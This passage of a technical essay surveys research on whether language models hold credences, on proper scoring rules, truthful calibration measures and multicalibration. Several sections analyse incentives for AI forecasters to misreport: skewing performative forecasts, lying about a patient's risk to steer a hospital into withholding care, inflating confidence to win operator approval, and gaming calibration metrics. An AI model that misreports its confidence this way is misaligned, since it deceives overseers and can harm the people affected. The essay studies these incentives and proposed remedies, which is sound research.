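| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 | 7.7 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 15.2 | |

A more sensitive statistical test found extra information in the decisions for all 16 combinations of model and setting. The paper describes the gaps as small for the strongest models, which is fair for fever and diabetes. For heart disease, however, the decisions of GPT-5 with high reasoning still improved the prediction by about 10%, and DeepSeek's decisions improved it more than Llama's did.

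These failures may reflect random noise in the reports rather than knowledge that the models couldn't or wouldn't report. If a model's credence is 0.8 and it happens to write 0.6, its decision can still follow the 0.8 and so contain information that the report lacks. Repeated reports for the same patient had a standard deviation of about 0.10, so such noise probably explains some of the gap. Recalibrating the reports didn't eliminate the extra information in the decisions, but recalibration can't remove random noise.

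### Whether choices move with reports

A model that states random probabilities and makes random diagnoses passes the test above, because its decisions carry no information about any patient. So Yamin and colleagues also checked that choices shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. With two actions this is simple, because the model should diagnose the condition more often at higher probabilities. The check is harder when the model can also defer, because nobody knows how the model values deferring.

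Their solution is to give each action a score between 0 and 1 for how much more attractive it is when the patient is ill. They sort the reports into five bins and search for scores that make the average score rise from each bin to the next. The average clearly rose in 9 of the 16 combinations. Six more were consistent with a rise but also with no change between some bins. The average fell between bins only for Llama's decisions about fever, and with the best choice of scores the largest fall was just 0.011.

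If a model passes both tests, a nearly rational agent who sincerely held the reported probabilities could behave exactly as the model does. Yamin and colleagues describe passing as closer to "failing to falsify" the report than to proving it. A model that deliberately misreported could also pass.

The researchers also told the models that their answers would be judged by the Brier score. This should make no difference to an agent that is already reporting a fixed credence. The reports of GPT-5 and DeepSeek changed by 0.07 to 0.11, about as much as they varied between repetitions. Llama's changed by 0.22, more than twice its variation between repetitions.

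Models that did better on these tests did not tend to obey the law of total probability more closely, and no model was consistently best at obeying it. The two can differ because someone can act on a credence of 0.3 that a storm is coming while their other credences imply 0.4.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a model's credence as a hidden quantity that each answer measures with noise. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average outcome. Nine models answered 16 separate prompts about each case.

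Three of the prompts ask how likely the event is, as a number, on a five-point verbal scale and as a choice between five ranges. The other thirteen ask for decisions. One simply asks, for example, whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve use four probability thresholds, each framed in three equivalent ways. For a threshold of 20%, the model must:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%;
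- decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is four times as costly as screening a healthy person; or
- accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise.

The statistical model gives each case a single hidden number z between 0 and 1. The stated probability varies randomly around z. The chance of a yes to decision j follows

$$
\ln\frac{\Pr(a_j=1)}{\Pr(a_j=0)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0,
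$$

so it always rises with z. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse.

The measure of success was *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and less capable ones generally scored lower. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions, as it should have if, say, a model's bets followed one estimate of the risk and its screening decisions followed an unrelated one.

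For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate for a framing or domain the statistical model had not been fitted to. They also remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the stated probability alone, which kept over 90% of the predictive power above chance for the best models. For weak models, the stated probability was much less predictive.

Weaker models also responded differently to equivalent instructions, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another framing. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) had already examined whether models' actions match their beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder cite it as evidence of inconsistency. But a reluctance to bet doesn't show that a model lacks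 a credence, because risk-averse people behave the same way and the weaker models' choices still tended to rise and fall with a common hidden number.

### Whether the number belongs to the model or the case

The concordance might be high because some patients are plainly at greater risk than others. A 75-year-old with high blood pressure is more likely to have kidney disease than a healthy 25-year-old, and any sensible way of answering will rank them in that order. The hidden number might therefore describe the patient's visible risk factors rather than anything that deserves to be called the model's belief. Measuring how well one model's reports predict a different model's decisions would help distinguish these two possibilities.

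Another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments partly answers this objection, because it holds the case fixed. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, without asking for a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

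The model's decisions also depended on the reasoning that came before them. Reports made after one piece of reasoning generally predicted decisions made after the same reasoning better than decisions made after different reasoning about the same patient. The inferred number must therefore reflect something about the particular conversation as well as the patient.

This makes it harder to say whose belief it is. Before any reasoning, the network may have only a tendency to arrive at various credences, perhaps 0.2 in one conversation and 0.4 in another. Once the reasoning is in the context, later answers share a more definite credence. An honest report would then match the credence in that conversation. Neither of the two models is among the strongest, and a model that reasons better might reach the same number each time.

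### Whether the usual measurements track a credence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers generally mean statements such as "the model is 75% confident" literally. They think it plausible that models have credences, although they consider the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that even if models do have credences, the standard measurements may not detect them.

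One of Keeling and Street's concerns is that a written probability comes from random sampling, so the number is partly luck. Measuring credence by how often sampled answers agree has a different problem. The result depends on the *temperature*, a setting the user chooses that controls how random the sampling is. If a network gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 at the standard temperature of 1, "yes" gets 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.67 at a temperature of 2. The network hasn't changed, so these can't all be its credence. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and sampling from all possible words, but they know of no mechanism that would make the resulting frequencies match a credence.

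Using token probabilities doesn't avoid the difficulty. Suppose the next word is "yes" with probability 0.50, "sure" with 0.10, "no" with 0.25, "probably" with 0.10 and something irrelevant with 0.05. The model's credence in the claim might be 0.50 if only "yes" counts, 0.60 if "sure" also counts, or 0.71 if we also ignore everything that is neither a yes nor a no. None of these accounts for "probably", which also expresses an opinion about the claim.

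Smolin and Wilder's results weaken the worry about luck. They sampled every answer at a temperature of 1, and a single written probability from the best models still predicted most of what the other answers revealed. Whether this is evidence of credences depends on which of two senses of the word is meant. Keeling and Street call the first *behaviourist*. In this sense, a credence is a way of summarising consistent choices, which Smolin and Wilder did find. In the *mentalist* sense, which Keeling and Street think researchers usually intend, a credence is a real internal state that causes the choices, and a study of outputs can't establish that such a state exists.

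### Belief as a consistent answer

Some tests of honesty need a working definition of belief, though philosophers have not agreed on one. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as the answer it gives when it is not under pressure to lie, if it answers related questions consistently. They ask a neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no claims, add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict or the model gives no definite answer, they record "no belief". They count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts a recorded belief.

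Larger models passed the consistency checks more often. There is also some evidence that the definition captures something relevant to lying. Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been a lie, and its answers agreed with the researchers' labels 83.6% of the time.

The definition works for settled facts but cannot represent a credence of 1/2. On the same-digit question, a model that always replied that the chance was one half would have "no belief", because it commits to neither answer. A model that guessed yes or no at random would give the same answer to all five questions one time in sixteen, and would then count as having a belief. MASK's main score also counts "no belief" cases as not lying, so inconsistency can make a model look more honest.

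### Why a good summary may not be a belief

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything. Many philosophers hold that believing a claim requires an internal representation of it that the system stores and uses in the right way. On that view, Heddy's behaviour is evidence of a belief but isn't the belief itself. A hidden number that an outside statistician fits to sixteen answers might not correspond to any such representation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality or kinds of agency that people attribute to them.

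One reply is that most theories of belief are less demanding than the sceptic's. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers a range of theories, including some that require internal representations, and finds that almost all suggest that language agents can have beliefs. Dennett would say that beliefs are real in the way the equator is. There is no line on the ground, but it can still be true that a country lies on the equator.

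To judge a report, we only need a number that explains the model's choices well enough for the report to match it or fail to match it. We don't need to settle what belief is. The more serious problem is that choices may not determine this number. Dennett and Davidson both accept that two incompatible interpretations can fit the same behaviour equally well. Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.10 but screens the patient under the 20% rule. Its credence may be 0.25, in which case its report understates the risk, or 0.10, in which case it applies the rule too loosely.

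Smolin and Wilder's statistical model assumes the second interpretation, because it defines the hidden number to equal the stated probability on average. If a language model always halved its credences when reporting them, the analysis would show honest reports and decision thresholds at half the instructed level. Concordance would still be high, because halving every number doesn't change their order. The points where the models' decisions switched from no to yes are therefore more useful evidence on this question. Of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, switched closest to the instructed probabilities. It is therefore unlikely that Terra systematically understated its credences by a large amount, unless it distorted its decisions to match.

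### How far the premise survives

The claim that language models lack coherent beliefs combines the idea that no single credence lies behind a model's answers with the idea that its credences don't fit together. For the strongest models, the first idea is mostly wrong on questions like those in these experiments, where a model can weigh the evidence in a short piece of reasoning. Their stated probabilities predict their choices well, and their small coherence residuals on Potash's test are further evidence against that idea. For small or older models, both ideas are still largely right. The heart disease results are a reason not to generalise too far even for stronger models, because GPT-5's decisions contained information that its reports lacked.

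None of these experiments used questions that are too hard to compute. On the same-digit question, when N ends in 1, a strong model could report 1/2, accept bets at better than even odds and decline bets at worse than even odds. By every behavioural standard here, it would have a definite but incoherent credence, and an honest report would be 1/2.

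## What the theorems about scoring rules assume

Suppose a model has a definite credence, such as 1/2 on the same-digit question. Whether a proper scoring rule gives it a reason to report that credence depends on how people use the rule. The usual proof concerns a forecaster who already holds a credence p and picks the report with the lowest expected penalty. People who train a network on the same formula instead calculate the average penalty over many cases and adjust the network's parameters to reduce it. This procedure works whether or not the network has credences, and it gives the network no reason to report them.

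### What training on a proper score guarantees

A forecaster with a credence expects the best score from reporting it, whichever strictly proper rule is used. In training, the choice of rule can matter, because training only selects among functions that the network can represent and the training procedure can find. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.10 in every case, and training can reach only two functions, one that always reports 0.02 and one that always reports 0.20. Under the Brier score, 0.02 does better on average because it is closer to 0.10. Under the log score, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, 0.20 does better on average, because a report of 0.02 receives a large penalty in the tenth of cases where the event happens.

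*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes an experiment in which copies of one language model learned to forecast news events under five strictly proper scoring rules. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, while the one trained on the log score had the best log score and the lowest calibration error.

If training could reach every function, the function with the lowest average loss would be the one that reports the true probability given the input. On the same-digit question, computing that function requires factoring N, so no real network is likely to learn it. A weaker guarantee still holds. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) states it in terms of post-processing, which replaces each reported value with another that depends only on the reported value. A predictor is perfectly calibrated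 exactly when no post-processing lowers its average loss under a strictly proper rule.

The proof starts with a calibrated predictor, for which a fraction v of the cases with report v are positive. Because the loss is proper, no other report has a lower average loss on those cases. Conversely, if a different fraction w are positive, replacing v with w lowers the loss. For example, if only 60% of the cases with a report of 0.70 are positive, changing the report to 0.60 lowers the average Brier penalty on those cases by 0.1², or 0.01.

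This argument assumes that training would have found any improvement of this kind, but not that it found the best possible function or that the model has credences. The assumption can fail for simple models. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with one input, x, which is spread evenly between −3 and 1 in negative cases and between −1 and 3 in positive cases. If the two kinds of case are equally common, the right probability of a positive case is 0 when x is below −1, 1/2 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three flat steps. The curve with the lowest log loss reports about 0.67 at x = 0.5, but only half the cases with that report are positive.

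A deep network can do better because a few extra layers can carry out simple post-processing. Błasiok and colleagues therefore argue heuristically that well-trained networks should have few such improvements left. They also prove an approximate version of the guarantee. If no gentle adjustment of the reports can reduce the average squared loss by more than 0.01, then the *smooth calibration error*, a standard measure of miscalibration, is at most 0.1.

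The guarantee is also weak, because even the reasoner who always reports 1/4 on the same-digit question is calibrated.

### Calibrated answers without an incentive

There is good evidence that language models acquire some calibration in this way. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied *base models*, which have only learned to predict text. They sampled many answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models from several families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, although nobody had trained them to express confidence.

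The explanation extends the argument about post-processing. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its most likely answer, such as "Paris", 70% of the time, but those answers are right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by giving them less often. To do that it has to adjust its first word, which requires predicting, before it starts writing, how likely it is to answer "Paris", but not whether "Paris" is correct.

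Under this explanation, calibration should fail when a model reasons step by step, because the model usually can't predict at the start where its reasoning will lead. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it does. Calibration also fails in models trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions, since that training doesn't minimise log loss on text. The models people normally use have had this training and often reason before they answer, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

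### Two authors who disagree

Log loss can also push a network away from coherence. Dragonevskiy proves this for the earlier example of two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. The two write equally often. Each has a preferred style, uses it with probability (1 + r)/2, and otherwise writes in the other author's style. Here r measures how well style identifies the author, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

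Because the log score is strictly proper, the network with the lowest possible loss gives the claim, in each style, the true frequency with which text in that style asserts it. In the first author's style, Bayes' theorem gives

$$
P(\text{asserts}\mid\text{style 1})=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1+r}{2}}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1+r}{2}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1-r}{2}}=\frac{1+r}{2}.
$$

The same calculation gives (1 − r)/2 in the second author's style. A bettor can sell the network a ticket on the claim in the first author's style and buy one from it in the second's. The payouts cancel whether or not the claim is true, so the bettor keeps the difference in price, r.

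With r = 0.4, the network gives the claim 0.70 in one style and 0.30 in the other. The bettor gains 0.40 for certain, or 0.20 per ticket traded. A network that answered 0.50 in both styles would not lose money to this bettor, but its average log loss would be 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the inconsistent one. More data or a larger network wouldn't remove the inconsistency, because the inconsistent answers minimize the average log loss.

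Neither answer is a mistake about the text, because style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but replies that people who ask a chatbot a question choose the wording or the language for their own reasons. Their choice isn't evidence of whether the claim is true, so the answer shouldn't depend on it. A model can't learn this from the training loss, because the loss doesn't compare its answers to the same question in two formats.

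Both points seem partly right. The Dutch book only exists if we read the two numbers as credences in the claim, and the theorem gives a reason not to. The truth of the claim doesn't appear in the calculation. The theorem shows that a network can become a perfect predictor of text without acquiring a single credence, but it leaves open whether the network could acquire one in another way, such as through later training on questions and answers.

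Measurements on small models fit this picture. Dragonevskiy put the same claims to several models in a Russian yes/no format and an English true/false format. The guaranteed profit per ticket averaged 0.15 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.02 for the 3B version and 0.06 for the 7B version. The 7B model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but the median profit on bets about mountain heights and river lengths was above 0.4. Dragonevskiy found this pattern after seeing the results, so it isn't a test of the theorem, and the models had also received further training that the theorem doesn't describe. Potash and Smolin and Wilder found much greater consistency in the strongest models, which suggests that developers can remove most of the effect, at least for ordinary changes of wording.

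### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even when a forecaster has a credence and wants a good score, the standard proof needs further assumptions, including that the report doesn't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy and notes that most later work relies on it. The assumption often fails. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads, and a forecast of a bank run can help cause one.

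Researchers call such forecasts *performative*. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, count one as honest if it equals the probability that the forecaster believes after making it. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast r of a bank run, and readers' reactions make the probability of a run

$$q(r)=0.8+0.2\,(r-0.8).$$

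Only a report of 0.80 is honest, because any other report leads to a different probability. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.160. But a report of 0.90 raises the probability of a run to 0.82, and the expected penalty is then

$$(0.90-0.82)^2+0.82\times 0.18=0.154.$$

This is the lowest penalty available. The forecaster loses a little accuracy but makes the outcome more predictable, which lowers the penalty by more than the lost accuracy raises it. With the Brier score and two outcomes, the gap between the best report and the belief equals the report's influence on the outcome times the report's distance from 1/2, as long as the best report isn't 0 or 1. Here the gap is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

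Changing the scoring rule helps only to a limited extent. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper rule rewards a dishonest report in some situation where the report influences the outcome. When they model that influence as a random smooth function, an honest report is almost never the best one. For two outcomes, they can design rules that keep the best report as close to an honest one as they like, but the stakes then vary exponentially across ranges of probabilities. For three or more outcomes, no rule can do this.

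Honesty wouldn't remove the problem. In the paper's version of the bank example, if the forecaster reported 0.10, 0.60 or 0.90, the probability of a run would match the report. The expected Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09 respectively. The two extreme forecasts therefore score equally well, and better than 0.60, although a run is nine times as likely after a report of 0.90 as after a report of 0.10.

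Oesterheld and colleagues assume, in a footnote, that the AI system has explicit beliefs. Training without this assumption can lead to a more honest result. For example, if a network reports a 0.90 chance of a run and runs occur in 82% of cases, it learns to report 0.82. Runs then occur in 80.4% of cases, the next round of training moves the report to 0.804, and the reports settle at 0.80. Each update treats the observed outcomes as fixed, so it never rewards the network for influencing them. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several training methods of this type converge to honest reports under suitable conditions.

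This protection is limited because a trained model might itself search for reports with a high expected score, as Hudson (2025) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Developers could also unintentionally create the problem by repeatedly keeping whichever of several models scored best in deployment.

### Asking what would happen under each decision

Sometimes no honest forecast exists. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% leads to a risk of 20%, and any forecast of 70% or less leads to a risk of 90%. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, which denies these patients the extra care.

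The hospital can instead ask for two forecasts, one for each decision. If the forecast affects the patient only through the decision, both have correct answers, 90% without care and 20% with it. But the hospital can score only the forecast for the option it chooses, which gives the forecaster a new reason to lie. An honest forecaster gets an expected Brier penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, because the hospital provides the care. A forecaster who says 90% without care and 95% with it persuades the hospital to withhold care, and expects a penalty of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

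Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't generally prevent this. They show that a forecaster rewarded partly for good outcomes and partly by a proper score can have the right incentives, but the hospital then has to put a value on every outcome.

Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and rewarding each for how much it outscores the others. A more predictable outcome helps all of them equally, so none of them gains by steering the decision. Suppose one forecaster tells the lie above and a second is honest. Under one of Hudson's decision rules, the hospital goes by the most favourable forecast for each option, so it provides the care. The liar's forecast of 95% then scores worse on average than the honest 20%, by 0.75², or about 0.56. Hudson proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the option they would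 choose if they knew the true probabilities. However, the proof assumes that every forecaster knows those probabilities, which is a strong assumption for forecasters with limited computing power.

### When a report earns something besides its score

An AI agent might state its confidence that a software change will work, and its operator might let it proceed only if that confidence is high enough. An agent that values approval then has reason to consider both approval and its score when choosing what to report. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) find in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that the operator's best approval rule in this situation always gives some agents a reason to misreport, unless they value approval so much that the score can't deter them.

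Suppose the operator wants to approve actions with at least a 60% chance of success, and the agent values approval as much as 0.04 points of Brier score. If the operator sets the bar at 0.60, any agent with a credence between 0.40 and 0.60 will report 0.60, because exaggerating by less than 0.20 worsens its expected score by less than 0.04. The operator can fix this by setting the bar at 0.80. An agent with a credence of 0.65 then reports 0.80, losing 0.0225 points in expectation, and gets approval. An agent with a credence of 0.55 would lose 0.0625 points by doing the same, so it reports honestly.

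The operator makes all the right decisions, but every agent with a credence between 0.60 and 0.80 reports 0.80. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a threshold of this type works for every strictly proper score. But to set it, the operator must know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy, and there is no established way to measure that for a language model.

Competition can have a similar effect. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a hidden fair coin determines whether a second coin lands heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3 on every toss. For a forecaster who hasn't seen any tosses, the right forecast for each one is 1/2, which also has the best expected log score. But over many tosses, a constant forecast of 2/3 will almost certainly score better than 1/2 if the second coin favours heads, as will a constant forecast of 1/3 if it favours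 tails. A forecaster who only cares about finishing first should therefore gamble on 2/3 or 1/3. Forecasting leaderboards can reward the same behaviour when many of their questions depend on one underlying event, such as an election.

### Calibration error as a reward

Evaluations of language models often report calibration error as well as, or instead of, a proper score, but low calibration error is a poor thing to reward. The usual method of computing it sorts cases into bins by reported probability. It takes the distance in each bin between the average report and the fraction of positive outcomes, then averages these distances over all the cases.

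In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an example with n cases whose true probabilities are 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. One forecaster reports these probabilities exactly, and another always reports 1/2. If every reported value has its own bin, each of the truthful forecaster's bins contains a single case. A case with true probability p has probability p of being positive, which puts the report off by 1 − p, and probability 1 − p of being negative, which puts it off by p. The expected calibration error is therefore 2p(1 − p), which averages about 1/3 over all cases. The other forecaster has a single bin, in which chance variations mostly cancel, so the error is close to zero.

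The following figures are for 1,000 cases. Using ten bins reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, whereas the Brier score ranks the forecasters correctly.

| Expected value (lower is better) | Reports the true probabilities | Always reports 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, one bin per value | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Calibration error, ten equal bins | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.25 |

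Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that, for all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every report with the average report never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes, so this effect isn't specific to binning.

When outcomes arrive one at a time, a forecaster can also use later reports to offset calibration error from earlier bad luck. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which outcomes come in threes: a fair coin toss, then a certain no, then a certain yes. A truthful forecaster reports 1/2, 0 and 1, and has some calibration error because the tosses rarely split exactly evenly. A strategic forecaster also reports 1/2 for the toss, but then reports 1/2 again for the certain no if the toss came up yes, or for the certain yes if it came up no. Exactly half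 of the strategic forecaster's reports of 1/2 then turn out positive, so they appear perfectly calibrated, even though in every group of three they reported 1/2 for an outcome they knew for certain.

### Calibration measures that reward the truth

Haghtalab and colleagues call a calibration measure *truthful* if reporting the true probabilities minimises its expected value. Proper scoring rules have this property but don't measure calibration, because even a perfect forecaster of fair coin tosses has a Brier score of 0.25. All the existing calibration measures they examined were far from truthful. Their own measure is the average error on a random half of the cases. Because forecasters don't know which cases will count, they can't reliably cancel one error with another, so the expected error from truthful reporting is within a constant factor of the lowest achievable.

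In August 2025, Hartline and colleagues published the first perfectly truthful measure for yes-or-no forecasts made all at once. For each possible boundary between 0 and 1, it splits the cases into those with reports below the boundary and the rest. It adds up the differences between report and outcome within each group, squares each total, and divides the sum of the two squares by the square of the number of cases. The measure is the average of this result over all boundaries.

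To see why this works, consider a bin B in which case t has report $r_t$, outcome $y_t$ and true probability $p_t$. If the outcomes are independent,

$$
\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_{t\in B}(r_t-y_t)\Big)^2\Big]=\Big(\sum_{t\in B}(r_t-p_t)\Big)^2+\sum_{t\in B}p_t(1-p_t).
$$

The first term is zero for truthful reports. The second is noise, and its sum over both bins doesn't depend on how the forecaster divides the cases between them. The usual squared calibration error divides each bin's total by the size of the bin, which makes noise in small bins count for more and rewards a forecaster for putting cases in the same bin.

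A measure can be truthful in this sense and still barely reward knowledge. In the example with 1,000 cases, the new measure's expected value is about 0.000167 for both forecasters, and only about 0.15% worse for the one who always says 1/2. Under the Brier score, that forecaster's expected penalty is 50% higher than the informed forecaster's. A forecaster who needed a lot of computation to find the true probabilities would have almost no reason to do it under the new measure.

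Lu and colleagues extend the approach to questions with more than two possible answers. Many evaluations check only the probability a model gives its top answer. Squaring isn't enough for these, because the model can also lower the error by changing which answer it ranks first. Adding a small penalty for wrong answers fixes this. In tests on image classifiers, changing the number of bins from 2,000 to 5 could reverse the ranking of models under the standard error measure, while the truthful versions gave more stable rankings.

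*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when outcomes arrive one at a time, any measure that can tell calibrated from uncalibrated forecasts will reward misreporting in some situations. For example, suppose n fair coin tosses are followed by n certain yeses, and every toss comes up no. A forecaster who keeps reporting 1/2 will look perfectly calibrated at the end, while one who truthfully switches to 1 will look terrible. But the chance of n noes in a row is only 1/2ⁿ, and the paper constructs measures for which the possible gain from misreporting is almost exponentially small. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) finds a more serious conflict with truthfulness for measures that also limit the losses of people who act on the forecasts, although the conflict largely disappears if the true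 probabilities contain a little random noise.

All these results define truthfulness relative to a probability p that exists before the report. Hartline and colleagues allow p to be either the true probability or the forecaster's subjective belief, and these differ on the same-digit question. If a forecaster reports 1/2 for each of T random values of N that end in 1 or 9, the expected value of Hartline and colleagues' measure is 1/(4T). If p is the true answer for each N, 0 or 1, the noise term is zero and the whole error counts as misreporting. If p is a credence of 1/2, the forecaster is truthful and the whole error is noise. The measure has the same value either way, so it can't be used to determine which p the report should match.

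## Multicalibration: being right on average within many groups

Multicalibration avoids the question of which p a report should match, because it compares reports only with outcomes. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). One of their concerns was a lender that gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that number equals the community's average repayment rate, the reports are calibrated there, but the lender still turns away members who would very likely repay.

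### Definitions

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, use a convenient form of the definition. Let x be a case (here, a question and whatever information comes with it), f(x) the report, and y the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. An *auditor* is a function c that gives each case a weight between −1 and 1. A predictor f is *multiaccurate* for a class C of auditors, with tolerance γ, if

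$$
\big|\,\mathbb E[\,c(x)\,(y-f(x))\,]\,\big|\le\gamma\quad\text{for every } c\in C.
$$

If c is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, this requires the average report in the group to be close to the fraction of yes outcomes there. For *multicalibration*, the auditor's weights may also depend on the report:

$$
\big|\,\mathbb E[\,c(x,f(x))\,(y-f(x))\,]\,\big|\le\gamma\quad\text{for every } c\in C.
$$

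An auditor can now select, for example, the medical questions on which the predictor reported 0.80, so the predictor has to be right on average at each reported value within each group.

The same-digit question shows the difference. Suppose a system reports 1 if N ends in 1 or 9 and its hundreds digit is even, and reports 0 otherwise. If the auditors look only at N's last digit, this system is multiaccurate, because its average report matches the true frequency of 1/2 for N ending in 1 or 9 and 0 for the rest. But only half of its reports of 1 are correct, so it isn't multicalibrated.

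The expectation is over all cases, so errors in small groups count for less. With a tolerance of 0.01, the reports can be off by 0.10 on average in a group with a tenth of the cases, and by any amount in a group with fewer than 1% of them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead measure the error relative to the size of the group, so their algorithm needs a minimum group size.

Neither definition refers to belief. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe each case as having a true probability, but they allow all of these probabilities to be 0 or 1, as they are for the same-digit question.

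### What counts as a group

The strictness of multicalibration depends on the class of auditors. If the only group is the set of all cases, the constant report of 1/4 on the same-digit question passes. If every set of cases is a group, the groups include the set of all N for which the answer is yes and the set for which it is no. Reports would have to average 1 on the first set and 0 on the second, so only a predictor that always gives the right answer could pass.

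Hébert-Johnson and colleagues choose an intermediate set of groups, those that a bounded computation can recognise from the information about a case. The bound might allow combinations of four attributes, decision trees of limited depth, or any circuit of polynomial size. For a language model, a group can be defined by any property of the question that a bounded procedure can compute, such as its topic, its language, whether it contains a negation, or the last digit of N. Whether the two primes match is also a property of N, but if the hardness assumption holds, no feasible procedure can compute it, so a model can be wrong on average in the group where they match and still be multicalibrated.

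The procedure also has to work before anyone knows the outcomes, so "questions that the model got wrong" is not a group. Otherwise, a critic could always wait for the results and then point to a set of cases that turned out better than predicted, which might reflect something the predictor overlooked or just luck. If a simple computation could have picked out the set in advance, the predictor should have taken it into account.

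Properties of the model's own reasoning can also define groups. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) describes a predictor that estimates whether a model's answers are correct and was already multicalibrated across topics. It gave a set of answers about computer security an average probability of 76%, and 75% of them were correct. But only 50% were correct where the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning, compared with 91% of the rest.

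### The correction algorithm

A simple procedure turns any predictor into a multicalibrated one:

1. Start with any predictor f, such as a constant report.
2. Search C for an auditor whose correlation with the errors, b = E[c(x, f(x))(y − f(x))], is greater than γ or less than −γ. If there is none, stop.
3. Replace each report f(x) with f(x) + b·c(x, f(x)), rounding anything below 0 up to 0 and anything above 1 down to 1. Return to step 2.

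If the procedure stops, the predictor is multicalibrated by definition. To see that it does stop, consider what a correction does to the average squared error L, which is the Brier score. Before any rounding, the new error is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E[(y-f-bc)^2] &= L(f)-2b\,\mathbb E[c\,(y-f)]+b^2\,\mathbb E[c^2]\\
&= L(f)-2b^2+b^2\,\mathbb E[c^2]\\
&\le L(f)-b^2,
\end{aligned}
$$

where the last step holds because c² is never more than 1. Rounding can only reduce the error further, because y is 0 or 1. Each correction therefore lowers the squared error by at least b², which is more than γ². A constant report of 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4, and the error can't go below 0, so there are fewer than 1/(4γ²) corrections. With a tolerance of 0.01, that is fewer than 2,500.

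Groups overlap, so a correction for medical questions may spoil the reports on questions in French. The algorithm may then have to correct those reports, and perhaps the ones on medical questions again. This can't go on forever, because every correction lowers the total squared error.

The proof doesn't depend on how complicated the truth is. Each correction adds one auditor to the predictor, so if the auditors take little compute, the final predictor takes fairly little too. A multicalibrated predictor is therefore feasible even for questions whose answers are infeasible to compute. An accurate model can also become multicalibrated without losing accuracy, since the corrections only reduce its squared error.

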